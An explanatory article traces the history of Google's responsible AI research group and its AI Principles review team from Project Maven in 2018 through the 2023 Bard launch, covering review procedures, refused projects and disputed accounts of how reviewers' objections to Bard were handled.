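# Google's Responsible AI research group and its AI Principles reviewers

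## How Google came to have two responsible AI groups, 2018 to 2021

From 2021, Google divided its work on responsible AI between Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology (RAI-HCT), a research group led by Marian Croak, and the Responsible Innovation team, led by Jen Gennai, which reviewed projects against the company's AI Principles. More senior people elsewhere in the company made the final decision on whether a product launched.

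"Responsible AI" is the industry's name for efforts to make AI systems fair, safe, explainable and respectful of privacy. Google's two responsible AI groups had different origins, though press accounts often treat them as a single "AI ethics team". Google set up the review team in 2018 to apply a new ethical charter, which it published during a staff revolt over a military contract. It assembled the research group in 2021, after a dispute in which it lost both leaders of its best-known team of ethics researchers.

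### Project Maven and the AI Principles

In April 2017, the US Defense Department began Project Maven, a programme that used AI to interpret drone video. Google signed an 18-month contract that September to supply AI tools for the project. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to conceal the deal by working through another contractor, ECS Federal. It also reported that executives played the deal down as a $9 million contract while expecting it to grow to $250 million a year.

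Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) pointed out in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that the same analysis of footage could also help the military aim drone strikes. By early April 2018 more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Their central demands, printed in The Washington Times (2018), were that Google cancel its work on Maven, and publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". The number of signatures later passed 4,000, and at least a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

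Google published its AI Principles the same month. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) places them in the wake of the Maven controversy, which fits the timing. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) dates the first work on an ethical charter to 2017, before the staff letter. The protest may well have shaped what the charter said about weapons, but it cannot explain the whole document.

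In the first of the charter's two parts, Google listed seven objectives for assessing its AI work. AI should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy safeguards, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit the other six. Under the social benefit objective, Google would go ahead where it believed that the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. For the last objective, it would consider a technology's main purpose and likely use, whether the technology was unique or widely available, the scale of its impact, and how closely Google was involved.

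In the second part Google named four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

1. Technologies that cause, or are likely to cause, overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and then with safety constraints.
2. Weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
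3. Technologies that collect or use information for surveillance in violation of internationally accepted norms.
4. Technologies meant for a purpose that conflicts with human rights or with widely accepted principles of international law.

This was less than the signers of the Maven letter had asked for. Google said in the same post that it would go on working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The ban on weapons also turns on a technology's principal purpose or implementation, and people could reasonably disagree about whether software that labels objects in drone footage falls under it. The first exclusion is hardly a prohibition at all, since it lets a risky project through if someone judges the benefits large enough. (Google took the explicit pledges on weapons and surveillance out of the charter in February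 2025.)

In June 2018, Google described its AI Principles as "concrete standards" that would govern its research, products and business decisions. Six months later, in a progress update, it said they were "intentionally high-level" so that they could adapt as technology changed, and acknowledged that they could conflict with one another. Most cases therefore needed a reviewer to decide how the Principles applied.

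### The Responsible Innovation team

Gennai founded the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to fill that role. She came from Trust and Safety, the part of Google that deals with abuse and harmful content, where she led user research and started a team that tested products for fairness. Gennai, who ran the reviews, had also helped write the Principles, according to *Jen Gennai*, her Google staff biography. In *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022), a company interview with both group leaders, she recalls that her managers had wanted a company-wide group on the social benefits of AI since 2016, and that in 2017 she joined the people writing the charter.

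The team began with about half a dozen full-time employees, all specialists already at Google. Part-time members added other expertise, and by December 2018 the team included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, policy and privacy advisers and lawyers. Google had by then carried out more than 100 reviews, and a year after publishing the Principles it said it had reviewed hundreds of projects. That is a heavy load for a team of this size, even with part-time help, but the figures count reviews across the company, and Gennai's staff did not do all the work alone.

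From the start, Google put other people above the Responsible Innovation team. According to the December 2018 update, the team handled daily operations and first assessments; a group of senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, contributed specialist knowledge; and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), the first of its yearly progress reports, specifies that the senior experts had the "authority to make product or technology launch decisions", while the Responsible Innovation team was responsible for standards, precedents and the material that decision-makers used.

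The Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), a group of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, sometimes stopped projects. In 2020 it held back new services for reading people's emotions from their faces. Gennai told Reuters, in an article that Euronews ran as *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), that cultures associate facial cues with feelings in different ways, so a system that infers emotion could be insensitive. Her team did much of the groundwork for the review process, and executives made the decisions.

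Google also announced an external advisory council on AI on 26 March 2019, but ended it on 4 April. In a note added to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), Google said the council could not work as it wanted "in the current environment". The company promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions and later consulted outside experts, but the reviewers and the executives who ruled on their cases remained Google employees.

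### The Ethical AI team loses its leaders

The research side began separately in 2017, a year before the Principles, when Google created an Ethical AI team to study the moral implications of new technology. Google recruited people from under-represented communities and a range of disciplines. The team was led by two scientists, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who was already well known for showing that facial recognition systems identified white people more accurately than Black people. The team published papers and built tools, but it had no formal place in the review process that Google described in 2018 and 2019.

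The troubles in Google's ethical AI group became public in December 2020, but The Star's *Google ethical AI group’s turmoil began long before public unravelling* (2021) traces them back at least two years. The article draws on more than a dozen current and former employees and academic researchers, who described earlier disputes over how Google handled allegations of harassment, racism and sexism.

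The conflict escalated over a paper that Gebru had written with Mitchell and others on the dangers of large language models. These text-generating systems already supported parts of Google Search, and the company later built its chatbot Bard on them. Executives told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said that it ignored too much relevant research, including work showing recent improvements. Gebru responded with conditions for staying at the company.

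Google and Gebru disagreed about how she left. Google said that she had offered to resign and that it had accepted. Dean wrote to staff about respecting "her decision to resign", according to Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research* (2021). Gebru said that Google had fired her by email and that she had not offered to resign. *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* reports that managers took her conditions as an ultimatum and treated it as a resignation, which explains Google's interpretation but does not show that it was right. In both accounts, Google ended the discussion. More than 2,600 employees signed a letter supporting Gebru.

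In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its corporate network after she had used an automated script to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. It fired her on Friday 19 February, a day after announcing a reorganisation of its research teams, as Tech Brew's *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (2021) reported. Google said it fired her for sharing internal documents with people outside the company. On the day of the firing, Dean apologised to staff for the handling of Gebru's exit and announced new policies.

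None of these accounts describes Gennai's Responsible Innovation team as taking part in the dispute, which was about whether researchers could publish a paper and involved the management of Google Research. Google mentioned the affair in one passage of its 2021 progress report, without naming anyone. It said that after "a prominent researcher left", it had made its review of research papers more consistent and transparent and had assigned human resources specialists to sensitive departures. Former members of the Ethical AI team saw less change. Alex Hanna, a senior research scientist who left in February 2022, called the approval of papers "arbitrary" and said the result depended heavily on the reviewer.

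### Croak takes over the research teams

The reorganisation of 18 February 2021 put Croak in charge. She was a vice president of engineering with more than 200 patents, many of them in the technology that carries phone calls over the internet, and she had spent six years at Google on work such as keeping its services reliable. Her doctorate combined social psychology with quantitative analysis. A few days after Gebru's exit, she had moderated a meeting of researchers and the Black Googlers Network with Dean and another research manager, Megan Kacholia.

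Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, reported that Croak took over the Ethical AI team along with people who worked on fairness in machine learning, computer vision and language processing, and engineers who built fairness products. Kacholia, whom employees had criticised for dismissing Gebru, no longer oversaw these researchers. But Croak would report to Dean, so the group still answered to the executive who had defended Google's account of Gebru's departure. Gebru called it "incredibly hurtful" that Croak, whom she had admired, was lending legitimacy to what Dean and his subordinates had done. A member of the Ethical AI team complained that its members were the last to hear of the change.

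Google asked Croak to make sure it developed AI responsibly and with a positive impact, through a new centre of expertise inside Google Research. In *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021), she talked about frameworks, software and best practices that researchers and engineers would design together, and about supporting both pure and applied research. She also wanted calmer debate in a field where people disagreed about basic terms, asking, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" Her brief did not include the power to approve or block products.

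On 11 May 2021 Croak announced at a Wall Street Journal event that Google would double her team to 200 researchers "in the coming years", which implies that it had about 100 at the time. Pichai had also promised a larger operating budget. The newspaper's report, reprinted as Kanebridge News' *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*, says the money would go to a team that evaluates code and products to avert harm. The report is about Croak's group, which did some product work of its own, although the description sounds like Gennai's reviewers. Croak cited a phone app that detects abnormal heart rhythms from a fingertip. Her team had helped to find that tests produced more errors for people with darker skin, and the developers had to deal with this before release.

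Google gave no timetable or funding figure for the expansion. In Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute and an organiser of the 2018 staff walkouts at Google, said the company was promising to double a group it had just "very publicly decimated". Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the Ethical AI team, thought extra staff would be "nothing but posturing" while executives could still push out people they found threatening. Both objections concern whether researchers could publish or advise against the company's interests and keep their jobs, which hiring more people would not settle.

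### Where the groups sat, and how large they were

In 2021 RAI-HCT was part of Google Research, separate from the divisions that ran Search, Ads and YouTube. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the group, later said those divisions were "in no way, shape, or form" required to get ethics reviews from it. The Responsible Innovation team was a central team that served the whole company. It had not yet joined the Office of Compliance and Integrity, where later press accounts place it. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes that move as recent.

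It is unclear how many teams went into RAI-HCT. Google told reporters in 2021 that it had brought together ten, but wrote of "dozens" in its progress report for that year. Tulsee Doshi, the group's head of product, put the original number at five or six in Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022). They may have been counting units of different sizes, and the membership also changed when Google moved the accessibility team to another part of the business.

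The headcounts do not match well either. In the 2021 report Google described Croak's RAI-HCT alone as "growing to 200 experts". In March 2022 Reena Jana, who worked on the Responsible Innovation team, wrote that the two groups had more than 200 people between them. Both statements can be true, because "growing to" describes a target and "more than 200" sets no upper limit. But RAI-HCT was probably still short of its target, since Jana would likely have given a higher joint figure if it had already reached 200. In June 2022 Hanna said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Google declined to give Tech Brew a headcount. There is no firm figure for Gennai's team after the original half-dozen. The "hundreds" of employees whom Google counted in 2021 as taking part in AI Principles work came from dozens of teams, and most of them did not report to her.

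## How research and review divided the work, 2021 to 2022

Marian Croak and Jen Gennai described their teams' roles in a joint interview in March 2022. Croak's group, RAI-HCT, conducted scientific research and built open-source tools. Gennai's Responsible Innovation team set policy, ran the central governance structure and assessed the ethics of projects. Croak said that responsible AI meant "the technical realization of our AI Principles", and that her researchers relied on Gennai's staff to understand the problems they were trying to solve.

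Gennai avoided calling her staff the "ethics" team. She told the software company HubSpot in an interview that people disagree about what is ethical and that she did not want to imply that colleagues were behaving unethically. Others at Google used the word more freely. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, the RAI-HCT engineer, told Emerging Tech Brew that his division gave product teams "AI ethics reviews". He probably meant informal advice from researchers, since Gennai's team did the formal AI Principles reviews.

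Lemoine said that if RAI-HCT's members could not convince a product team that ethics would improve its product, the team carried on without them. He thought YouTube and Safe Search were exceptions, because they hear from customers when something goes wrong. Dylan Baker, who had left the group that February, saw little incentive for teams to change anything for ethical reasons.

Some of the group's work reached products. RAI-HCT worked with Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, to introduce his ten-tone scale for checking whether image software works for people of all skin colours. The industry had relied on a six-point scale that leans towards lighter tones. A dermatologist devised that scale in 1975 to assess sensitivity to ultraviolet light. By the end of 2022 Google was using Monk's scale in the Pixel 7 phone, Google Photos and Image Search.

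### The steps of a review

A product team could get help before any formal review. It could bring questions to office hours with experts or ask for fairness testing, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, a post from July 2022. Before launch, it could then request an AI Principles review. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page outline, has four steps:

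1. Intake. Any team can ask for advice, and reviewers also consider a running list of new research papers, product ideas and other projects. They pick out the AI Principles that apply.
2. Analysis. Reviewers estimate the scale and scope of the likely benefits and harms. They apply precedents, much as courts use case law, and consult Google's own specialists in privacy, security or fairness.
3. Adjustment. Reviewers recommend technical tests and ways to reduce harm, and the team changes its project. If necessary, they also consult outside advisers, such as human rights experts.
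4. Decision. Reviewers decide whether Google should pursue the application. If several products might be affected, the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC) decides instead. Either decision can become a precedent.

RAI-HCT's tools were most useful in the adjustment step. Google's outline links to Fairness Indicators for checking a model for unfair bias, and Croak named that tool as an example of her group's work.

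In the July 2022 post, Google listed the possible outcomes as approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and "non-approval". In its progress report for that year, it instead said that reviewers gave "launch guidance", which could mean approval, approval with recommendations or "more holistic rework". The second list omits refusal, although the same report covers a model that Google decided not to release. Most projects got approval as long as the team applied the reviewers' suggestions.

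Reviewers often asked for fairness testing, or for a data card or model card, which documents a dataset or model for its users. Google said the number of reviews that led to such a card rose by 68% in the year to July 2022, but it did not give the totals.

### Weighing harm, and the three tiers

In 2022 the Responsible Innovation team adopted an updated risk assessment framework. It defines risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency, so a mild harm that happens constantly can rank alongside a severe one that is rare. Reviewers estimate the inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguards, and then look for ways to reduce it. To help them, Google compiled a taxonomy of harms from published research and hundreds of its own earlier analyses.

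Reviewers also considered the harm of not launching. Google gave the example of software that helps doctors diagnose disease. Such software may raise fairness and privacy questions, but withholding it could leave patients without a useful treatment or test. Counting this harm is reasonable, but it favours the product team, which knows the intended benefits better than anyone, while the harms of launching may fall on people who take no part in the review.

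Reviewers needed more specific tests for the charter's list of excluded applications, and in 2022 the Responsible Innovation team piloted a framework for surveillance. Reviewers look at the end use, such as whether the monitoring is targeted or indiscriminate, and at whether the user is a government, another public body, a company or an individual. They then consider safeguards, such as a contract that requires face blurring. Google worked with BSR, an outside business and human rights organisation, to settle on legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality as minimum norms. Reviewers applied the framework to Dynamic World, a dataset that tracks land use from satellite images in near real time, and concluded that its social benefit outweighed the potential harm.

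Google arranged these checks in three tiers. In the bottom tier, product teams had their own specialists in user experience, privacy, and trust and safety. The middle tier included the Responsible Innovation team, the Privacy Advisory Council, and separate review bodies for cloud computing, hardware and health. One of these bodies, the Health Ethics Committee, was created in 2020 with members from bioethics, clinical medicine, law and business.

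The ATRC was the top tier. Its rotating members ruled on urgent escalations and on cases that could affect several products or set a precedent. They also made policy across product areas. They had to weigh ethical risks against business opportunities, and some of them presumably ran businesses that stood to gain from a launch. Google did not list RAI-HCT in any of the three tiers.

### The Translate dataset

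The clearest example of the two groups working on the same project is a dataset that Google Translate released in June 2021. *A Dataset for Studying Gender Bias in Translation* (Stella, 2021) explains that traditional systems translate each sentence separately. However, the clue to a person's gender may be in another sentence. Spanish often leaves out the subject pronoun, so a system translating into English has to supply "he" or "she" and may guess wrong. The Translate researchers had built a model that used the surrounding sentences, and they needed a way to test it.

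The researchers applied for an AI Principles review and asked for fairness testing. Reviewers from Gennai's team looked at why the researchers had chosen Wikipedia biographies, how they balanced men and women, and how they covered names from outside the West. The reviewers recommended a data card, a format RAI-HCT had designed. Mahima Pushkarna, a designer in that group, created the card with the Translate team.

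In the data card for *Translated Wikipedia Biographies*, Austermann, Linch and colleagues describe 138 passages from English Wikipedia, with professional translations into Spanish and German. Of these, 63 are about women, 63 about men and 12 about rock bands or sports teams. The researchers warn users that the set has no non-binary people, because they could not find enough examples, and list the project's budget as one of the limits on the sample. On this small dataset, they found that their new model made 67% fewer gender errors than models that translated sentence by sentence.

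This was an easy case, though, because the Translate team had volunteered for the review and probably gave up little by producing the card. The account of the collaboration also comes from an insider, since Jana, who wrote up the interview with Croak and Gennai, was one of the three reviewers.

Reviewers were sometimes firmer. In 2021 another research team asked them to review a dataset that labelled people in photographs by perceived gender and age range. Such labels help researchers detect bias but are themselves sensitive. According to Google, the reviewers required a data card explaining the project's details and limitations.

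### A questionnaire from the researchers, and testers among the reviewers

In June 2022 RAI-HCT introduced its own way of checking products inside Google, the Product Maturity Model Assessment. Product teams filled in a long questionnaire about their machine-learning models and how they used them. Research scientists, engineers, product managers and others wrote the questions and updated them as the field changed. A dashboard showed each team its results and specific actions for moving its models from one "maturity level" to the next. Google was also building shared software to automate most of the technical work behind the questions.

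In *Responsible AI*, Croak and Gennai (2023) called this a company-wide tool for monitoring products. Neither they nor Google's 2022 report mentions a score that a team must reach before launch. A team with a poor result probably received a list of things to fix and was not required to delay its launch.

Nusrat (2022) reported in *Meet 3 women who test Google products for fairness* that the ProFair (short for "proactive product fairness") testers worked for the Responsible Innovation team, although the interview's account of the division might suggest that hands-on testing belonged to RAI-HCT. The testers designed and ran fairness tests before launch, trained other employees to do the same, held focus groups, and tried to provoke models into failing.

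Some of this work was close to research. ProFair testers spent nine months with Google researchers on a dataset for recognising landmarks. They worked out which kinds of landmark to include and how much training data each needed. Two of the women in Nusrat's article, Anne Peckham and N'Mah Y., appear to be the "Anne P." and "N'Mah Y." whom Gennai named as reviewers of the Translate dataset. If so, the same people tested products and reviewed them. Volunteers supplemented their work, and one programme grew from 75 people at the end of 2021 to 423 in 2022.

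RAI-HCT's work contributed to launch decisions. In February 2023, Kathy Meier-Hellstern, a director in the group, gave a presentation on adversarial testing, which means giving a model inputs that are likely to make it fail. Testers collect or write the inputs and run them through the model. Software and human raters then label the outputs, and the testers report the results to decision-makers. According to Meier-Hellstern (2023) in *Responsible AI for Generative Models*, one purpose was to inform launch decisions by measuring the remaining risks. RAI-HCT could therefore provide evidence against a launch, but it had no vote under Google's published procedure.

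### Projects that Google refused or limited

Many of the refusals Google has made public came from Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other companies. Cloud had two review committees, Iced Tea and Lemonaid, which were separate from both Gennai's team and RAI-HCT. Iced Tea reviewed building blocks that many customers might use, and Lemonaid reviewed custom systems for particular customers, according to Andrew Moore, who led Cloud's AI work (Kahn, 2022, *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*).

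In September 2020, Cloud considered helping a financial firm decide whom to lend to. It expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. In October, Lemonaid's members voted unanimously against the project because a system that learned from past lending could repeat discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. They also stopped all deals related to creditworthiness until Cloud could resolve the problem, according to a Reuters article republished by Insurance Journal as *How Big Tech Ethics Panels Are Putting Brakes on AI* (2021).

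Google confirmed the pause in its 2021 progress report but described the committee as four senior executives who all had to agree, whereas Reuters reported a panel of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. Perhaps the larger group discussed the deals and the executives decided, or the membership changed between the vote and the report.

Moore said that Google had also avoided a system that would judge callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice, because of the risk of racial or ethnic bias. Iced Tea blocked 13 new emotion labels, including embarrassment and contentment, for a photo analysis service. That followed the ATRC's 2020 ruling against new emotion-reading services, so the ATRC's decisions did constrain the committees below it.

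The ATRC had also backed Cloud's proposal in 2018 not to sell general-purpose facial recognition until Google had worked through the technical and policy questions. Cloud later developed a much narrower service that recognises celebrities, and released it with the ATRC's approval.

Gennai's team was more directly involved in the case of Imagen and Parti, two models that generate images from written descriptions. AI Principles reviewers recognised that users could create deepfakes, pornography or harmful stereotypes, and Google blocked images of people even in its first internal tests. Employees complained, partly because other companies' models had no such block. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and showed that an existing face classifier worked well on them. As a result, Google could allow images of people as long as no photorealistic face appeared. (Google did not say whether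 these researchers belonged to RAI-HCT.)

Google still decided not to release Imagen to the public without further safeguards. In early tests, the model tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

Several of these refusals were provisional. Lemonaid told Cloud's sales staff that the unit hoped to develop credit products someday. According to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023*, the company weighed the risks of photorealistic people against the benefits to small businesses and creators, and by 2023 had decided to offer image generation with filters and strict testing.

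### Whether teams had to have a review

All of these projects reached a reviewer, but many others may not have. Through 2022, Google said that teams "can request" an AI Principles review and that it encouraged employees to take part. By contrast, it said that the Privacy Advisory Council "reviews all projects" for privacy concerns.

Two employees told Bloomberg in April 2023 that ethics reviews of products and features were "almost entirely voluntary". The article, which Insurance Journal ran as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), lists research papers and Cloud's products and customer deals among the exceptions. Gennai's team also ran a mandatory "sensitive topics" review of AI research in areas such as biometrics, identity features and children. WIRED reported in January 2024 that AI Principles reviews were not mandatory for most teams.

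At the end of 2023, Google said, "We conduct AI Principles reviews for all generative AI projects". This does not necessarily contradict the press reports, because the employees were talking about Google's products in general, not just generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. For example, a team could still have launched an update to a video-ranking system without a review.

An earlier ATRC decision also supports Google's statement. In 2021 the council ruled that research on large language models could continue cautiously, but that no such model should launch without a full AI Principles review. Review was therefore already formally compulsory for one important kind of generative AI. Google has not published a list of launches that went ahead without review, so outsiders cannot tell how closely teams followed this rule or how many other teams volunteered for review.

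Reviewers did not always make the final decision, even when review was compulsory. According to Google, a single member of Cloud's deal committee could block a contract by withholding agreement. Gennai's team could set conditions or refuse approval, but the ATRC took over cases that might affect several products. Those cases would include many of Google's most important AI projects, including LaMDA, the language model on which it later built Bard.

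### The reviewers move to the compliance office

During 2022 Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, while RAI-HCT stayed in Google Research. Google said the move would provide "more centralized governance across all Google product areas" and called it a sign that its governance was maturing. The reviewers' new risk framework already drew on the office's practices, and Google had designed it with upcoming US and European rules in mind.

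The move made sense if Google expected AI reviews to become a legal duty. But compliance staff usually check whether a company follows rules set by someone else, and Google had written the AI Principles itself and could change them. The move also did not make review compulsory. In the report announcing it, Google still only encouraged employees to take part.

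## The Bard launch and the reviewers who advised against it, 2021 to 2023

In 2022 most Google products could still skip an AI Principles review, but a chatbot built on the language model LaMDA could not. In 2021 the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC) had made a full review compulsory before the launch of any large language model. Google did not say in its summary of the decision that the review had to be favourable, so a product team could apparently comply even if the Responsible Innovation team's reviewers advised against a launch, as long as more senior people accepted the risk.

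### Eleven reviews of LaMDA

Google was slow to release LaMDA. By the end of 2022 the model had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews. Google named fairness, factual accuracy and anthropomorphism (people's tendency to see human traits in a machine) as concerns. AI Test Kitchen, an online space where people outside the company could try experimental uses of LaMDA, needed more than one review. Google did not give the outcomes of the reviews, so their number does not show whether reviewers thought LaMDA was ready.

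The concern about anthropomorphism had a precedent at Google. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the research group RAI-HCT, had said publicly that LaMDA was sentient, and Google had rejected the claim.

The ATRC reviewed LaMDA twice in 2022 and decided that careful development, testing and guardrails mattered more than getting the technology to market quickly. In early November Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, took the same position in public, telling the Associated Press that Google did not yet want to let people generate text and images in bulk without controls. He did not think it would be responsible "to be the people driving that", according to Fortune (2023).

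### The code red and the green lane

OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks after that interview. Search Engine Land recounts that Google's management declared a "code red" in December and asked the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help. Google wanted chatbot features in its search engine within a year. A former employee told Fox Business, in *Former Google employee*, that ChatGPT was a "genuine threat to their whole business" and that Google had no competing product. Google had a competing model, but its executives had held it back.

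The fullest account of what happened next inside the review team is Bloomberg's article of 19 April 2023, which Insurance Journal republished. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former employees and saw internal documents. It reported that Google's leaders became more willing to take risks and thought the public might forgive a new product's faults if the company called it an experiment.

That December, according to Bloomberg, Jen Gennai called a meeting of her Responsible Innovation team and said the team might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready. Child safety still had to reach 100 percent, but Gennai suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for avoiding biased results.

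Endicott's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard* describes these figures as thresholds that products had to meet before release, which is probably too definite for the fairness figure. "Or something" sounds like a manager thinking aloud, and Bloomberg did not report that Google adopted 80% or 85% as a standard. It is also hard to know what an 80% score would mean for users without knowing how Google calculated it. Still, before any of the people who assessed products had evaluated Bard, Gennai was telling them that they should expect to accept more bias than before.

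The New York Times reported in April 2023 that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had met executives on the ATRC after ChatGPT came out and told them that chief executive Sundar Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI. The newspaper reviewed a recording in which Gennai, who was at the meeting, told her staff that Walker wanted AI projects to move faster, while some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards.

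In January 2023 the Times, citing an internal presentation, described a "green lane" for reviews. Google wanted the employees who checked whether technology was fair and ethical to approve new AI products more quickly. It also planned to let product teams do some reviews themselves and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. These changes concerned Gennai's team and the other review bodies, not RAI-HCT.

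Google was changing the speed of reviews, who carried them out and how much risk was acceptable, all at once. Faster reviews were not necessarily worse, since reviewers had already examined LaMDA eleven times and presumably did not need to start again with each new use. But changing the reviewers and the acceptable level of risk would have made approval easier even if reviewers had had plenty of time.

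### Layoffs, a memo and a staff protest

Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced about 12,000 job cuts on 20 January. Bloomberg reported that "the team working on responsible AI" lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programs. This may have been Marian Croak's RAI-HCT, as the name suggests, or Gennai's team, which handled governance. Three people would be a small loss for a group of around 200, though one of them held a senior post. If they came from RAI-HCT, Google was cutting staff from a group it had promised in 2021 to double.

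Pichai announced Bard on 6 February, a day before Microsoft was due to present a version of Bing with ChatGPT. Bard ran on LaMDA and was at first open only to "trusted testers". Later that month, in a leaked memo that CMSWire quotes, Pichai asked employees to spend two to four hours each testing it. Sissie Hsiao, who led the Bard team, later said that Google had wanted "quality over speed, but fast", according to Quartz.

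One Google employee wrote in an internal message group in February, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple questions badly wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) repeats other complaints from Bloomberg's article. One employee called Bard a "pathological liar". Another asked it how to land a plane and got advice that would have led to a crash, and a third thought that its answers about scuba diving could kill someone.

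Some employees, however, thought that Google's safety checks worked well and that Bard was safer than rival chatbots, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"*. Bad answers were also to be expected in a test meant to find faults. The more serious complaint was that Google might release Bard to the public before fixing those faults.

These messages were not part of an AI Principles review. Anyone at Google could criticise Bard in a message group. Members of the Responsible Innovation team wrote a separate risk evaluation in March as part of their job. SiliconANGLE conflates the messages with the evaluation, saying that employees took their concerns to an internal safety team and that Google then overruled a risk evaluation.

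On 21 March Google began to let the public use Bard in the United States and Britain. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, called it "an early experiment".

### Accounts of the risk evaluation

The New York Times disclosed the reviewers' objections on 7 April, and Bloomberg published its own account twelve days later. Gennai replied to both.

| | New York Times | Bloomberg | Gennai's replies |
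|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewers' advice | Two members of her team recommended blocking the release | Members of her team said that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm | Reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should proceed |
| What Gennai did | Removed the recommendation and played down the risks | Overruled the evaluation | Corrected inaccurate assumptions, added risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders |
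| The evidence | Two unnamed people familiar with the process | Unnamed people familiar with the matter | Her own statements, on the record |

Both sides agree that Gennai's reviewers assessed Bard before it opened to the public, that she changed or added to what they had written, and that Google went ahead with the launch. Gennai did not deny in these replies that the reviewers had advised against a launch, and her explanation that it was not their place to give such advice implies that they had.

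The newspapers' sources thought Gennai's changes had weakened the document, while she said she had added "more risks and harms that needed consideration". Both could be true, because an editor can add risks to a list, lower the severity of some of them and delete the sentence that advises against a launch. Neither newspaper published the evaluation, so readers cannot compare the two versions.

A former Google employee gave Fox Business a similar account in an article published after the 2024 backlash over images from Gemini, as Bard was by then called. The employee said that reviewers had called the model unsafe and that Gennai had edited their responses before sending them to the company's leaders. The article also includes Gennai's defence that the model was a preview product. The former employee might have been one of the earlier newspapers' sources, so the article adds little independent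 confirmation. The employee also complained more broadly that department heads could change who carried out a review and gave some reviews to people who did not understand the technology.

Gennai's defence depends on treating an experiment differently from an ordinary product. Google's published outline of the review process makes no exception for experiments, and the process ends with a decision on whether to pursue an application. Google also expected reviewers to give "launch guidance", which they could hardly do without a view on whether a product should launch. Another LaMDA experiment, AI Test Kitchen, had gone through several AI Principles reviews.

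Her position has some merit, though. Bard was a new kind of product, and its success or failure would affect Search and much else, so people above her team were always going to make the final decision. She may have thought that reviewers should describe the risks and let those people weigh them against the benefits. But a reviewer who has tested a product and concludes that it should not launch has learned something that a list of risks may not convey. The people who approved Bard needed to hear that conclusion too, even if they were free to disagree with it.

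Neither Gennai nor the newspapers said whether those people saw the reviewers' original recommendation. If they did, they knew about the objection and decided to take the risk, which was their job. Otherwise, they approved Bard without knowing that the people who had examined it most closely for ethical risks wanted to stop it.

### Who approved the launch

9to5Google notes that Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She told Bloomberg that she had escalated the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business. Endicott quotes her as saying that this group "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch", with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. If she is right, "overruled" is misleading, because she controlled what the leaders read and they made the decision.

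The group was probably the ATRC, although neither Gennai's statement nor the two newspapers' accounts of the Bard decision name it. In 2022, Google described the council as a committee of "senior product, research, and business executives", which closely matches Gennai's description. The council also ruled on urgent escalations and had already considered LaMDA twice. But Google could also have assembled a separate group of executives for Bard from the same parts of the company.

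If the ATRC made the decision, Google followed its published procedure, at least in outline. Reviewers assessed the model, their director escalated the case, and the council decided. The council, which had prioritized guardrails over speed the year before, would then have changed course within a few months of ChatGPT's release. If some other group made the decision, Google bypassed the body that had made the 2021 rule, on the most important product the rule had applied to so far.

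### How Google later described the launch

At the end of 2023 Google used Bard as a case study in its yearly progress report. It said that it had carried out extensive adversarial testing before the launch and had improved the model as a result. It had also released Bard gradually, starting with trusted testers from a range of backgrounds, so that the team could learn from real use. (Elsewhere in the report Google refers to Bard's "initial launch in May", probably meaning the much wider release that month.)

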